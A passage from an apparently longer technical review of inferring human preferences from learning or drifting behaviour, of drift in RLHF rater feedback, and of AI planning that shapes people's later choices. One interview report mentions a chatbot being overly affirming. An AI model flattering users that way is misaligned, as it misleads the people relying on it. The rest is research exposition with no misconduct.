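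Both methods can estimate policies from recorded behaviour, but in the experiments the records were already sorted by policy. Records of a person's behaviour don't come sorted this way. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues therefore group successive attempts at a task into bundles and treat each bundle as the product of one policy. They then infer the reward function from the changes between bundles. They assume gradient updates with a small, known learning rate, and represent the reward function with a neural network instead of a list of features.

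A bundle needs enough data to estimate a policy, but one that is too large mixes different policies, as pooling the jazz listener's weeks did. Sivakumar and colleagues used bundles of 15 attempts of 15 moves each, taken from 5,000 attempts on a 7-by-7 grid. A new learner trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, and one trained on the true reward scored 57.5. The first 750 attempts were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward function.

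The observer also had to guess the structure of the learner's neural network. The real network had 16 hidden units. Assuming 8 or 24 made no difference, but assuming 32 reduced the score to 46.9. The experiment did not test the effect of a wrong learning rate.

The paper also proves a limit on the error from bundling, but the limit is too loose to explain this result. One term in it is

4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ)

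where B is the number of attempts in a bundle and ε is the most that the learner's policy can change between attempts. With the experiment's values of γ = 0.999 and B = 15, this term alone exceeds the largest possible error unless ε is below about 0.00002. Over 5,000 attempts, such small changes could alter the probability of any action by at most nine percentage points, which seems too little to learn the task. The evidence for the method is therefore the grid experiment, not the theorem.

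Petriconi and colleagues recover a learner's current beliefs instead of the true rewards. They prove that the error is limited if the assumed learner differs only slightly from the real one. In one of their simulations, the proof applied only if the two learners' choice probabilities always differed by less than 20 percentage points. They left out runs that failed this condition, so the results don't show what happens when the assumed learner is very different from the real one.

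### What an observer can guarantee without the exact rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer can infer without knowing exactly how the learner updates. They consider two models.

A no-regret learner's total regret over T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = 2√T, for example, the learner's average regret per round is at most 0.2 over 100 rounds and 0.02 over 10,000. The learner can use any method that stays within the bound.

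A Boltzmann learner makes Boltzmann choices based on its current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough that the largest error in each round, summed over T rounds, is at most f(T). Such a learner can keep making mistakes forever. If β = 1 and one of two actions has a reward that is higher by 1, the learner still picks the worse action 27% of the time even when its estimates are perfect. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, so it is not a no-regret learner.

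The observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards, and produces an estimated reward function every round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure its error in several ways, each added up over all rounds:

- Best-response error is the reward lost by always taking the action that the estimate ranks highest.
- Policy error is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann choice probabilities under the estimated and true rewards.
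- Reward error is the largest mistake in the estimated reward of any action.

Best-response error is the easiest to keep low, because the observer only has to identify a good action. The other two require knowing how much worse the alternatives are.

### Copying the last action

For a no-regret learner, the observer can keep best-response error low by copying. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the situation is the same every round. The proof has four steps:

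1. In round 1, the observer picks any action. This loses at most 1.
2. In every later round, the observer gives the learner's previous action a reward of 1 and all other actions a reward of 0. The estimate therefore ranks the previous action highest.
3. The observer's loss in round 2 equals the learner's loss in round 1, its loss in round 3 equals the learner's loss in round 2, and so on. The losses from round 2 to round T add up to the learner's losses from round 1 to round T − 1.
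4. No loss is negative, so leaving out the learner's last round cannot increase the sum. The sum is therefore at most f(T), and the observer's total is at most 1 + f(T).

With f(T) = 2√T, the observer loses at most 201 over 10,000 rounds, only one more than the limit for the learner.

For tasks with many situations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues copy the learner's last action in each situation and give a limit of f(T) plus the number of situations. They support this limit with a single sentence, but the argument needs more care than in the simple case, because copying an outdated action could lead to situations the learner no longer visits.

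The guarantee holds only if the person being observed is a no-regret learner. The woman who gave up on the better restaurant after one bad meal is not, and an observer who copied her would also keep going to the worse one.

### Why the full reward function stays hidden

A no-regret learner may not need to find out, or show, how good the other options are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who has two actions, A and B, and always picks A. The true rewards could be 0.5 for both, or 1 for A and 0 for B. The learner has zero regret in either case, and the observer sees the same behaviour.

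The two possible values for A differ by 0.5, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. Since the observer never receives evidence that distinguishes them, the total reward error in that case is at least T/4, or 250 after 1,000 rounds, and the average error never falls. By a similar argument, policy error also grows in proportion to T.

This matters when the best option is no longer available. If a music service only has data on someone listening to jazz, it can choose what to play tomorrow, but it can't predict whether they would accept pop or turn the music off if the jazz catalogue disappeared.

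Guo and colleagues could recover full rewards because their observer knew the learner's exact algorithm. An observer who knows only roughly how often efficient learners try bad options can rank the options by how often the learner tried them, but can't determine how much their rewards differ. Over T rounds, an efficient learner tries a bad option about C · log T / gap² times, where the gap is how much worse the option is than the best one and C depends on the algorithm. If the observer guesses a C four times too large, they will estimate every gap at twice its true size, however long the record is.

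### What averaging achieves

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying every action, so the observer can recover all the rewards. The method is to count how often the learner has picked each action, and set

estimated reward(a) = (1/β) · (ln share(a) − average of ln share over all actions)

With β = 1 and shares of 80% and 20%, the estimates are +0.69 and −0.69. Only the difference between them matters, because adding a constant to both rewards wouldn't change the learner's choices.

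This is ordinary pooling, and it works because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the record. If the jazz listener picks jazz in 2 of their first 10 choices and in 80% of later ones, the pooled share reaches 75% after 110 more choices. A static method can therefore give the right answer eventually, though an observer who discarded the early choices would get there sooner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total estimation error grows like √T, the observer's total reward error grows at most slightly faster, like √(T · log T). The observer's average error per round therefore falls towards zero. But the proof counts only rounds after the learner has tried every action, which could exclude most of the record when there are thousands of songs. The bound also gets weaker as the rarest action gets rarer. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1, a learner with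 β = 10 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 rounds. The observer also has to know β. If the assumed β is twice the real one, all estimated differences between rewards are half their true size.

| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response error | At most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured to grow like √T |
| Policy error | Grows in proportion to T in the worst case | Conjectured to grow like √T |
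| Reward error | Grows in proportion to T in the worst case | Average falls towards zero with pooling |

For the Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can keep total policy error below a constant times β · √(number of actions × T), and that a similar limit holds for tasks with many situations. If so, best-response error would be limited too. The averaging result already implies weaker limits on both errors. If no action's estimated reward is wrong by more than e, choosing the action that looks best loses at most 2e in reward, and policy error is at most 2βe per round. Unlike the conjectured limits, these depend on the rarest action.

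### Discovering an old taste or acquiring a new one

All of these results assume that the true reward function is fixed. Seeing behaviour settle down doesn't confirm this. If the jazz listener's taste had really changed once and then stayed the same, pooling would eventually recover the new taste just as well.

More flexible models don't solve the problem either. A model whose reward function switches between weeks or depends on what the listener has heard can fit the listener's choices, but so can a model with a fixed taste and changing beliefs.

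Assuming an update rule can help distinguish these explanations. In the model of Petriconi and colleagues, the observer can calculate a learner's uncertainty from the record of choices, without seeing any rewards. With their simulation settings, the next experience after n earlier ones moves the learner's estimate by 1/(n + 2) of the difference between the actual and expected reward. This fraction is 1/12 after 10 jazz tracks and 1/202 after 200. After 200 tracks, ten more would raise the estimate by one unit only if they were on average about 21 units better than expected, when the normal variation between experiences is one unit. A listener who suddenly took to jazz at that point would therefore be much more likely to have changed their taste. But someone who gives recent experiences extra weight could also change this fast while learning, so the conclusion depends on the assumed rule being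 correct.

Measuring beliefs directly is safer. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman show how to include false beliefs in the model used to infer preferences. Someone who crosses town to a café that closed last week probably likes the café if they thought it was open, but the trip isn't evidence of that if they knew it had closed. This method also assumes a fixed policy, so an observer of the jazz listener would need to measure beliefs repeatedly.

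The service could ask the listener to predict how much they will enjoy a jazz track, and then to rate it after listening. On a ten-point scale, the two explanations might give these answers:

| Explanation | Week 1: predicted | Week 1: rated | Week 4: predicted | Week 4: rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered an old taste | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Acquired a new taste | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

People choose by what they expect, so the choices would be the same in both rows, but the ratings in week 1 would differ. Using the same recordings in both weeks would rule out the possibility that the service had started to play better jazz. But a listener who had become more skilled at listening, as in Stigler and Becker's account, or who had started to rate more generously, would also produce the second row.

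Another test is for the service to tell a random half of its new users, before they hear any jazz, how much listeners with similar tastes enjoyed it. If people already have a taste for jazz but don't know it, the informed group should choose more jazz in the first week and continue to do so. If they acquire the taste by listening, the information should make little lasting difference. The service should use a description rather than free samples, because samples would also provide the exposure that might create the taste. Some people may try jazz just because others like it, so their choices after the first few tracks are more informative than whether they try it at all.

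The service could also stop offering jazz for a month and then bring it back. Someone who had discovered a taste they already had should still know about it, so they should soon choose as much jazz as before. If they choose much less, the taste probably depended on regular exposure, although they may instead have forgotten which artists they liked. An immediate return to the old level would not show whether the taste was discovered or acquired, since an acquired taste can also last.

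## Training on human feedback that changes over time

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually can't run small tests on each rater to find out why their choices changed, as a music service can with a listener. They have a large collection of judgements from many people, given over months or years, and the standard methods pool these judgements.

Suppose raters compare two styles of answer 100 times a day for 100 days. They all prefer the old style for the first 80 days and the new style from day 81 on. In the pooled data, 80% of judgements favour the old style. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this data gives the old style an advantage of 1.39 in log-odds, and a language model trained on that reward will keep producing a style that raters no longer prefer. If collection continues at the same rate, it will take another 60 days for the pooled judgements to be evenly split.

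In this example, the developer would want to follow the raters. That isn't always so, because judgements can also drift for reasons unrelated to what people want.

### Criteria that develop during grading

People often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. The practitioners graded the outputs of a language model that had picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

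Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's grading criteria as they grade outputs. One participant in their study twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so labels can be consistent even when the grader has changed their mind.

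Participants might not have settled on criteria even with more time, because they were adapting them to this particular model's outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar behaviour and raises the question of how much of it is a genuine change in criteria and how much is a reaction to the outputs. The answer affects whether the later grades will still be useful for the next model. Someone who has discovered what they care about will probably apply the same criteria to a new system, but someone who relaxed a rule because one model kept breaking it may tighten it again.

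### Feedback relative to recent behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated policy-dependent feedback by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, every group saw the dog take the detour, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on its first step, given on a scale from −50 to 50.

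Participants gave this step an average of +9.8 if their dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had previously taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

To model this, MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the dog can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. If the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10, the trainer should give the detour +6 when the dog usually takes the bad route, 0 when it usually takes the detour, and −4 when it usually takes the best route. The experiment fits this only roughly, since participants punished a dog that repeated the detour instead of giving no feedback, and they may have done so out of impatience.

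The model also implies that praise fades as a good action becomes normal. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward can mistake fading praise for a sign that the action has become worse. In a robot experiment, this caused an earlier method, TAMER, to unlearn behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, which uses feedback to adjust the policy directly:

change in policy = learning rate × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability)

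In the COACH algorithm, positive feedback makes an action more likely, and zero feedback leaves its probability unchanged. A robot learned five behaviours through COACH, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the algorithm to deep neural networks and tested it in Minecraft.

COACH works because it applies each piece of feedback to the policy that the trainer has just watched. A database of stored ratings mixes feedback on many versions of a system, so the developer needs to record at least which version each rating refers to. This mixing should affect comparisons less. If a person compares actions a and b in the same situation, the baseline V(s) appears in both advantages and cancels out, leaving Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). For a single answer with no later steps, this difference doesn't depend on the system's usual behaviour.

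### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Real data support this distinction between ratings and comparisons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The analysis used only votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, a total of 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

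For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received enough votes both early and late for a direct comparison, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the seven months of 2024 data as at the beginning, with an estimated change of zero, give or take 1.9 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models.

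In the researchers' model, a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches a threshold r:

"both are bad" if max(quality of A, quality of B) < r

If A is worth 5 and B is worth 6, a voter with a threshold of 4 will vote for B. With a threshold of 7, the same voter will reject both, although they still think B is better.

Part of the rise came from new voters with higher standards, since people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. But individual voters also became harsher over time. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, though each identifier follows a network address and so may sometimes cover several people. Seeing strong models in the previous round did not make the next vote harsher. The dog trainers, by contrast, adjusted within two rounds, perhaps because they were watching one dog and had a clear idea of what it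 usually did.

The data do not contain the prompts, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not rule out that people had started to ask harder questions. When they adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length, the trend fell only to 1.57 points. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their threshold or were noticing more flaws, and they did not know which other AI systems voters had used.

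An old thumbs-down is therefore harder to reuse for training than an old comparison. An answer that a typical voter accepted in 2023 had a higher chance of rejection in 2024. The comparisons remained more reliable, but only for judging which model is stronger. Voters could have come to prefer shorter answers, for example, without changing the stronger model's overall share much.

### Tired raters

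*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At the start, each gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear trend for two of the three. Runs of five or more identical labels became more common in the batches where agreement between the labellers fell most steeply. This combination suggests that people had begun to label without paying close attention, although runs can also get longer because the texts are more alike.

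Autopilot pulls each answer towards the previous one instead of making answers more random, so a lower β in the Boltzmann formula would not describe it well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing for such distortions because they could pass from the labels into the reward model and then into the trained system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that fatigue can make the reliability of answers depend on the order of the questions. A developer who always asks the hardest questions last would therefore get the least reliable answers to the questions where good answers matter most.

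Fatigue is also easy to confuse with other causes of declining feedback. Trainers give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that this may be because the trainers are tired or because they see less need to comment. The developer should give tired trainers a break, but if trainers see less need to comment, the decline is a sign that the system is doing well.

### The kidney allocation study

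In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people the same moral questions several times. In each question, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

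Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of these completed at least three of the five sessions. All the results are based on these 404. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who did all five took a little over eight days. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and the position of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

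They measured how consistently a person answered a repeated comparison by

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer / times they saw the comparison

Someone who sees a comparison ten times and picks the same patient eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who chose by flipping a coin would average about 0.62 over ten answers, because random answers usually split unevenly.

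Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues measured how hard each choice was for each participant by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's other answers and using it to predict the log-odds of choosing one patient over the other. A prediction closer to zero meant a harder choice, and each unit closer to zero was associated with a stability score about 0.04 lower. People who weighed more features or took longer to answer were also less consistent.

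Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the instability is more than random noise. The link between instability and difficulty is weak evidence for this, because a static Boltzmann model also predicts less consistent answers when two options are close in value.

A comparison of whole sessions gives better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then used the models to predict 10,000 random comparisons. They calculated

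model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, the stability is 0.7. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. Constant random noise would lower agreement between any two sessions equally, so something about the participants probably changed, but growing boredom could have caused the decline.

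The researchers also measured how many features each person's choices depended on. Their measure, entropy, is 0 if one feature decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. They then divided participants at the median of each kind of stability:

| Repeated answers | Models of each session | Participants | Decision rules over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started simple and became simpler |
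| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started more complex and became simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Stayed complex and changed little |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Stayed complex, with large shifts in the weight of each feature |

The first two groups increasingly relied on the features that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they really thought, and their choices would look the same either way. A developer would have reason to ignore the change if it came from tiredness, but if people had worked out their views, their later answers are the better guide.

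To see how this affects AI systems, Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict participants' answers. Bradley–Terry neural networks trained separately on each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on half of everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group. Some of this gap can arise without preferences changing, since no model can predict random answers. But in the last group, errors also increased with the number of questions since training. This trend was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, though not quite for the second.

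No AI system influenced these participants, and the researchers trained their models on the answers afterwards. The study therefore shows how unstable people's moral choices can be without AI, and a study of AI influence would need to find more change than this. The present study covers only days, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so doctors or people with more at stake might be more consistent.

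### Giving recent judgements more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward can change with time:

P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). There is rarely enough data to estimate a separate reward for every moment. They therefore estimate only the reward at the present time T and give older judgements less weight in the training error:

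error = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · ln σ(r(A, T) − r(B, T))

Here A is the answer the rater preferred at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 gives nearly equal weights, as in ordinary pooling. With γ = 0.95, a judgement counts about half as much after 14 time steps. In the example of raters who changed their minds on day 81, the last 20 days provide 20% of the judgements but get about 65% of the weight, so the fitted reward favours the new style.

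Non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO) applies the same weights without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it, which gives

error = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · ln σ(τ · ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − τ · ln(π(B) / π₀(B)))

where π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and τ controls how far the two may differ. A simpler option is a sliding window, which counts the most recent judgements equally and discards the rest. In a small synthetic test the window reached similar accuracy but needed more training, perhaps because it throws away old judgements that are still partly useful.

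Son and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on data with simulated drift. In one test, two automatic reward models supplied the labels, and the researchers switched from one to the other partway through. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO was up to 20% more accurate on the final preferences than standard methods. In another test, the preferences shifted gradually from those in American survey answers to those in German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for static methods. Giving the model the date of each judgement made little difference. Without drift, NS-DPO did as well as the standard method.

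These tests suit recency weighting by design, since the newest labels were always the right ones. The theory has a similar limitation. For a simplified class of models, the expected loss in reward is at most roughly proportional to

d · √B / n^(1/4)

where d is the number of features, B is the total amount of drift and n is the number of judgements. If B is fixed, halving this limit takes 16 times as much data. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the limit gets larger as data accumulate. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a standard that keeps rising every month, as on Chatbot Arena. The recommended γ also depends on B, which a developer is unlikely to know, although in the synthetic test any value from 0.5 to 0.9 gave about the same final accuracy.

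Recency weighting makes sense when raters have improved their criteria or changed their values and the developer wants to serve their current views. But the weights depend only on a judgement's age, so they favour recent judgements whether the raters have reflected more or become tired. If the raters in the example had started labelling carelessly on day 81, their careless answers would get 65% of the weight. The method can also make policy-dependent feedback more misleading. Trainers praise a well-learned behaviour less and less, so emphasising recent ratings makes the behaviour look worthless. And if the judgements are merely noisy, the weights waste data. With γ = 0.95, 100 days of judgements carry about as much information as 39 days of equally weighted ones.

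*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving a reward model a few observed preferences as it runs, so that it can adapt without retraining. The model could then respond faster to real changes in people's preferences, but it could be misled just as quickly by a few preferences from a tired rater.

### Keeping fixed reference answers

When all raters drift together, a developer can measure the drift on one set of items and subtract it from another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this for 18 unchanged models. For each one, they estimated how much harsher voters had become every month on pairs that did not include it, then calculated

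adjusted verdict = verdict − monthly change estimated from other pairs

Before the adjustment, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse, with rejections rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the adjustment, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. A developer could make a similar adjustment by including the same saved answers in every batch of labelling work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for raters whose labels change.

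Calibration against saved answers corrects any drift that raters share, including shared fatigue and standards that rise with the quality of recent systems. It cannot correct one person's drift unless that person also rates the saved answers. It can also remove changes that the developer should keep. If people now need more from an AI system, the adjusted labels reflect an outdated standard, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest reporting both the adjusted and the current figures. If raters have refined their criteria, calibration can do harm by removing the improvement in their judgement as if it were an error.

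### Asking again

Repeated questions can separate noise from change, provided that some repeats are close together and others far apart. If a person picks the same patient with probability p, two answers in one session will differ with probability

2 · p · (1 − p)

which is 18% for p = 0.9. If p has fallen to 0.7 by the next session, answers from different sessions will differ 34% of the time. The extra 16 points are evidence of drift. The kidney study included both kinds of repeat, but its response stability measure pools them.

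Repeated questions can't show why someone's answer changed, and they make sessions longer, which adds to fatigue. People who remember an earlier answer may also repeat it for consistency, like the participant using EvalGen. When the developer knows that the criteria have changed, it is better to show people their old grades and let them correct them. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who update a marking scheme and then go back to the essays they have already marked.

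Another reason to ask again is that people may find out later whether an answer was any good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on the advice. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust ratings changed for 40 of the conversations and fell for 32 of those.

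The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities, and five independent tests would produce at least one such result more than 20% of the time even if nothing had changed. The study also had no comparison group that gave a second rating without a chance to use the advice. High first ratings tend to fall on a second measurement anyway because ratings are noisy, a problem that also misled early research on choice and preference. The study shows that developers can collect delayed ratings during everyday use, but it does not establish how much these differ from immediate ones.

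### Asking for reasons

The interviews in the same study are more informative than the ratings. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. The participant thought less of the answer because they had new information, not because they wanted something different. A developer who knew this would correct the old label instead of gradually reducing its weight. Keswani and colleagues also argue for collecting reasons, because even several sessions of choices did not reveal why their participants changed.

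Recording the reasons for a grade is most useful when the grading criteria later change. For example, two EvalGen users relaxed their rule about proper nouns. If they had recorded how many entities broke the rule in each output, instead of only giving a thumbs-down, the developer could have applied the new rule to the old outputs without asking for new grades.

Explanations take effort, however, so they may tire raters faster. They are also less reliable when people don't know what influenced them, as in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. Such people could sincerely describe a shift caused by an AI system as a considered change of mind. Asking people questions can also change their answers. One of Gebreegziabher and colleagues' participants said the repeated questions had made them notice how often the chatbot was overly affirming, and they began to take its praise less seriously.

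## Planning when the AI's actions change later human choices

Repeated questions can change how people judge a chatbot. Similarly, an AI system's own actions can change what its user knows, expects or wants, and so change the user's later choices. To plan for this, the system needs a model of the user's internal state, which it can't observe.

The usual approach repeats four steps:

1. Keep a probability for each internal state the person might be in.
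2. For each available action, use the update rule to predict how the action would change the person's state.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected total reward over all the remaining rounds.
4. Observe how the person responds and revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The revision in step 4 is

new probability of a state ∝ P(response | situation, state) · old probability of the state

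Suppose a warehouse robot can't lift heavy boxes, and there is a 50% probability that a new colleague knows this. Someone who knows helps with a heavy box 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't know helps 30% of the time. If the colleague helps with the first box, that is evidence that they already knew, and the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If the robot then drops a heavy box in front of them, the probability rises again because seeing the drop can teach them that the robot can't lift heavy boxes.

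Step 3 takes the most computation, because a plan has to cover every way the person might respond. With two possible actions and two possible responses per round, ten rounds produce about a million possible histories. The general form of the problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and most of the methods below try to make a POMDP small enough to solve.

### Failing early to teach a partner

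Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people clear a table together with a robot arm. The person could put cups in a blue bin, move the bins, or empty the water bottles, while the robot could put bottles in a red bin. People didn't know that the robot could knock the blue bin off the table when it reached for the nearest bottle, or that it couldn't lift the farther bottle while the bottle was full.

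Both partners wanted as many objects in the bins as possible. The robot's model contained the true payoffs, but the person had to learn them:

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, people only clear the cups at first because they have no reason to do more. After each round, they have probability α of learning the best response to the robot action they just saw, and they learn nothing about the robot's other actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues set α at 0.9.

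The best plan depends on how many rounds are left. Over three rounds, always trying for both bottles earns nothing in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, a total of 7.56. Always taking the nearest bottle earns 6.78, and staying idle earns 6. Over two rounds the order reverses, with 4 for staying idle, 3.8 for the nearest bottle and 3.6 for both. Failing in the first round is therefore worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to benefit from it. The failure serves the same purpose as the early rounds of the assistive bandit, in which the trained assistants let people try every option.

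The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed a different update rule, in which a person who learns from a round learns the best response to all of the robot's actions at once. Under that rule, the robot should take the nearest bottle first, earning 1, and then try for both, for a predicted total of 8.56. But if people learn only about the action they saw, the plan is worth 4.6, because the second round earns nothing.

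In an experiment with 60 participants, teams with the first robot scored 42% higher than teams with the second. The difference was 52% in another version, where the experimenter asked participants after each round how they would respond if the robot repeated its action, and entered the answer into the robot's program. In the first version, six of ten people who worked with the second robot didn't empty the bottle in round 2, because they had never seen the robot fail to lift it.

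Both robots planned with history-dependent models, so the experiment shows the benefit of a more accurate update rule and doesn't test a static model. A robot that expected people to go on clearing only the cups would have stayed idle and scored 6. According to the model, that is higher than the 4.6 expected with the wrong update rule. Modeling learning incorrectly can therefore be worse than ignoring it, as it was for the assistants trained for the wrong kind of learner.

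The plan is less sensitive to how quickly people learn. Only 73% of participants emptied the bottle in round 2, while the model assumed 90%, but trying for both bottles remains the best plan as long as α is above about 0.63. The model was also wrong about why people emptied the bottle. Three of eleven did so in the first round, before they had any evidence that it mattered, and explained that there was enough time. A robot that treats an emptied bottle as proof of learning would be too confident that such people had learned.

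Asking people what they have learned also makes planning much easier. Without asking, the robot has to track whether each action is untried, possibly learned or definitely learned, which gives 3^m combinations for m actions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 actions. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that if the robot can tell what the person has learned, it is optimal to stop teaching once the person has learned the best response to some action, and then repeat the best action they know. If a better action were worth teaching later, it would have been worth teaching earlier, when more rounds remained to benefit from it. With this rule, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds. But in the experiment, asking made no significant difference to the scores.

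### Learning how a partner's strategy changes

Nikolaidis and colleagues could write the update rule by hand because only a few moves mattered. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had a robot learn the rule from experience. They assume that the partner has a hidden strategy that stays the same during an interaction and may change before the next:

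next strategy = f(current strategy, what happened in this interaction), possibly with some randomness

One neural network turns the record of the last interaction into eight numbers that stand for the partner's next strategy. A second network uses those numbers to predict what the robot will experience in the next interaction. Training the two networks together makes the numbers represent whatever about the partner affects the robot, so nobody has to list or label the partner's strategies. Reinforcement learning then finds actions that maximise the robot's reward across many interactions.

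In one simulation, a pursuer had to reach a hidden target on a circle. Between rounds, the target moved one way if the pursuer had finished inside the circle and the other way if it had finished outside. A version of the method that maximised each round's reward separately reached the target accurately every time. The full version stopped short or overshot so that the target moved back and forth near the pursuer's starting point. This made it less accurate in each round but earned it more reward in the long run.

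The researchers also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last been, and the blocker learned to stop 91% of shots, compared with 44% for a standard method that did not model strategy. When the researchers gave the blocker a bonus for stopping shots on the left, the full version of their method got the striker to aim left 41% of the time. The maximum was about 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

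The method performed worse with partners that had longer memories. Xie and colleagues changed the simulated target so that its direction depended on where the pursuer had finished in most of the last N rounds, and gave the pursuer the records of all N rounds.

| Rounds the partner's strategy depends on | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1.74 |
| 7 | −3.23 |
| 9 | −3.05 |
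| 11 | −4.49 |

A pursuer with no model of strategy scored −5.16, and one that could see the target scored −0.56. The method achieved about 97% of this possible improvement with a memory of one round, but only about 15% with a memory of eleven. Randomness in the partner reduced the reward less. When the random variation in the target's steps was as large as the average step, the reward fell only to about −1.7.

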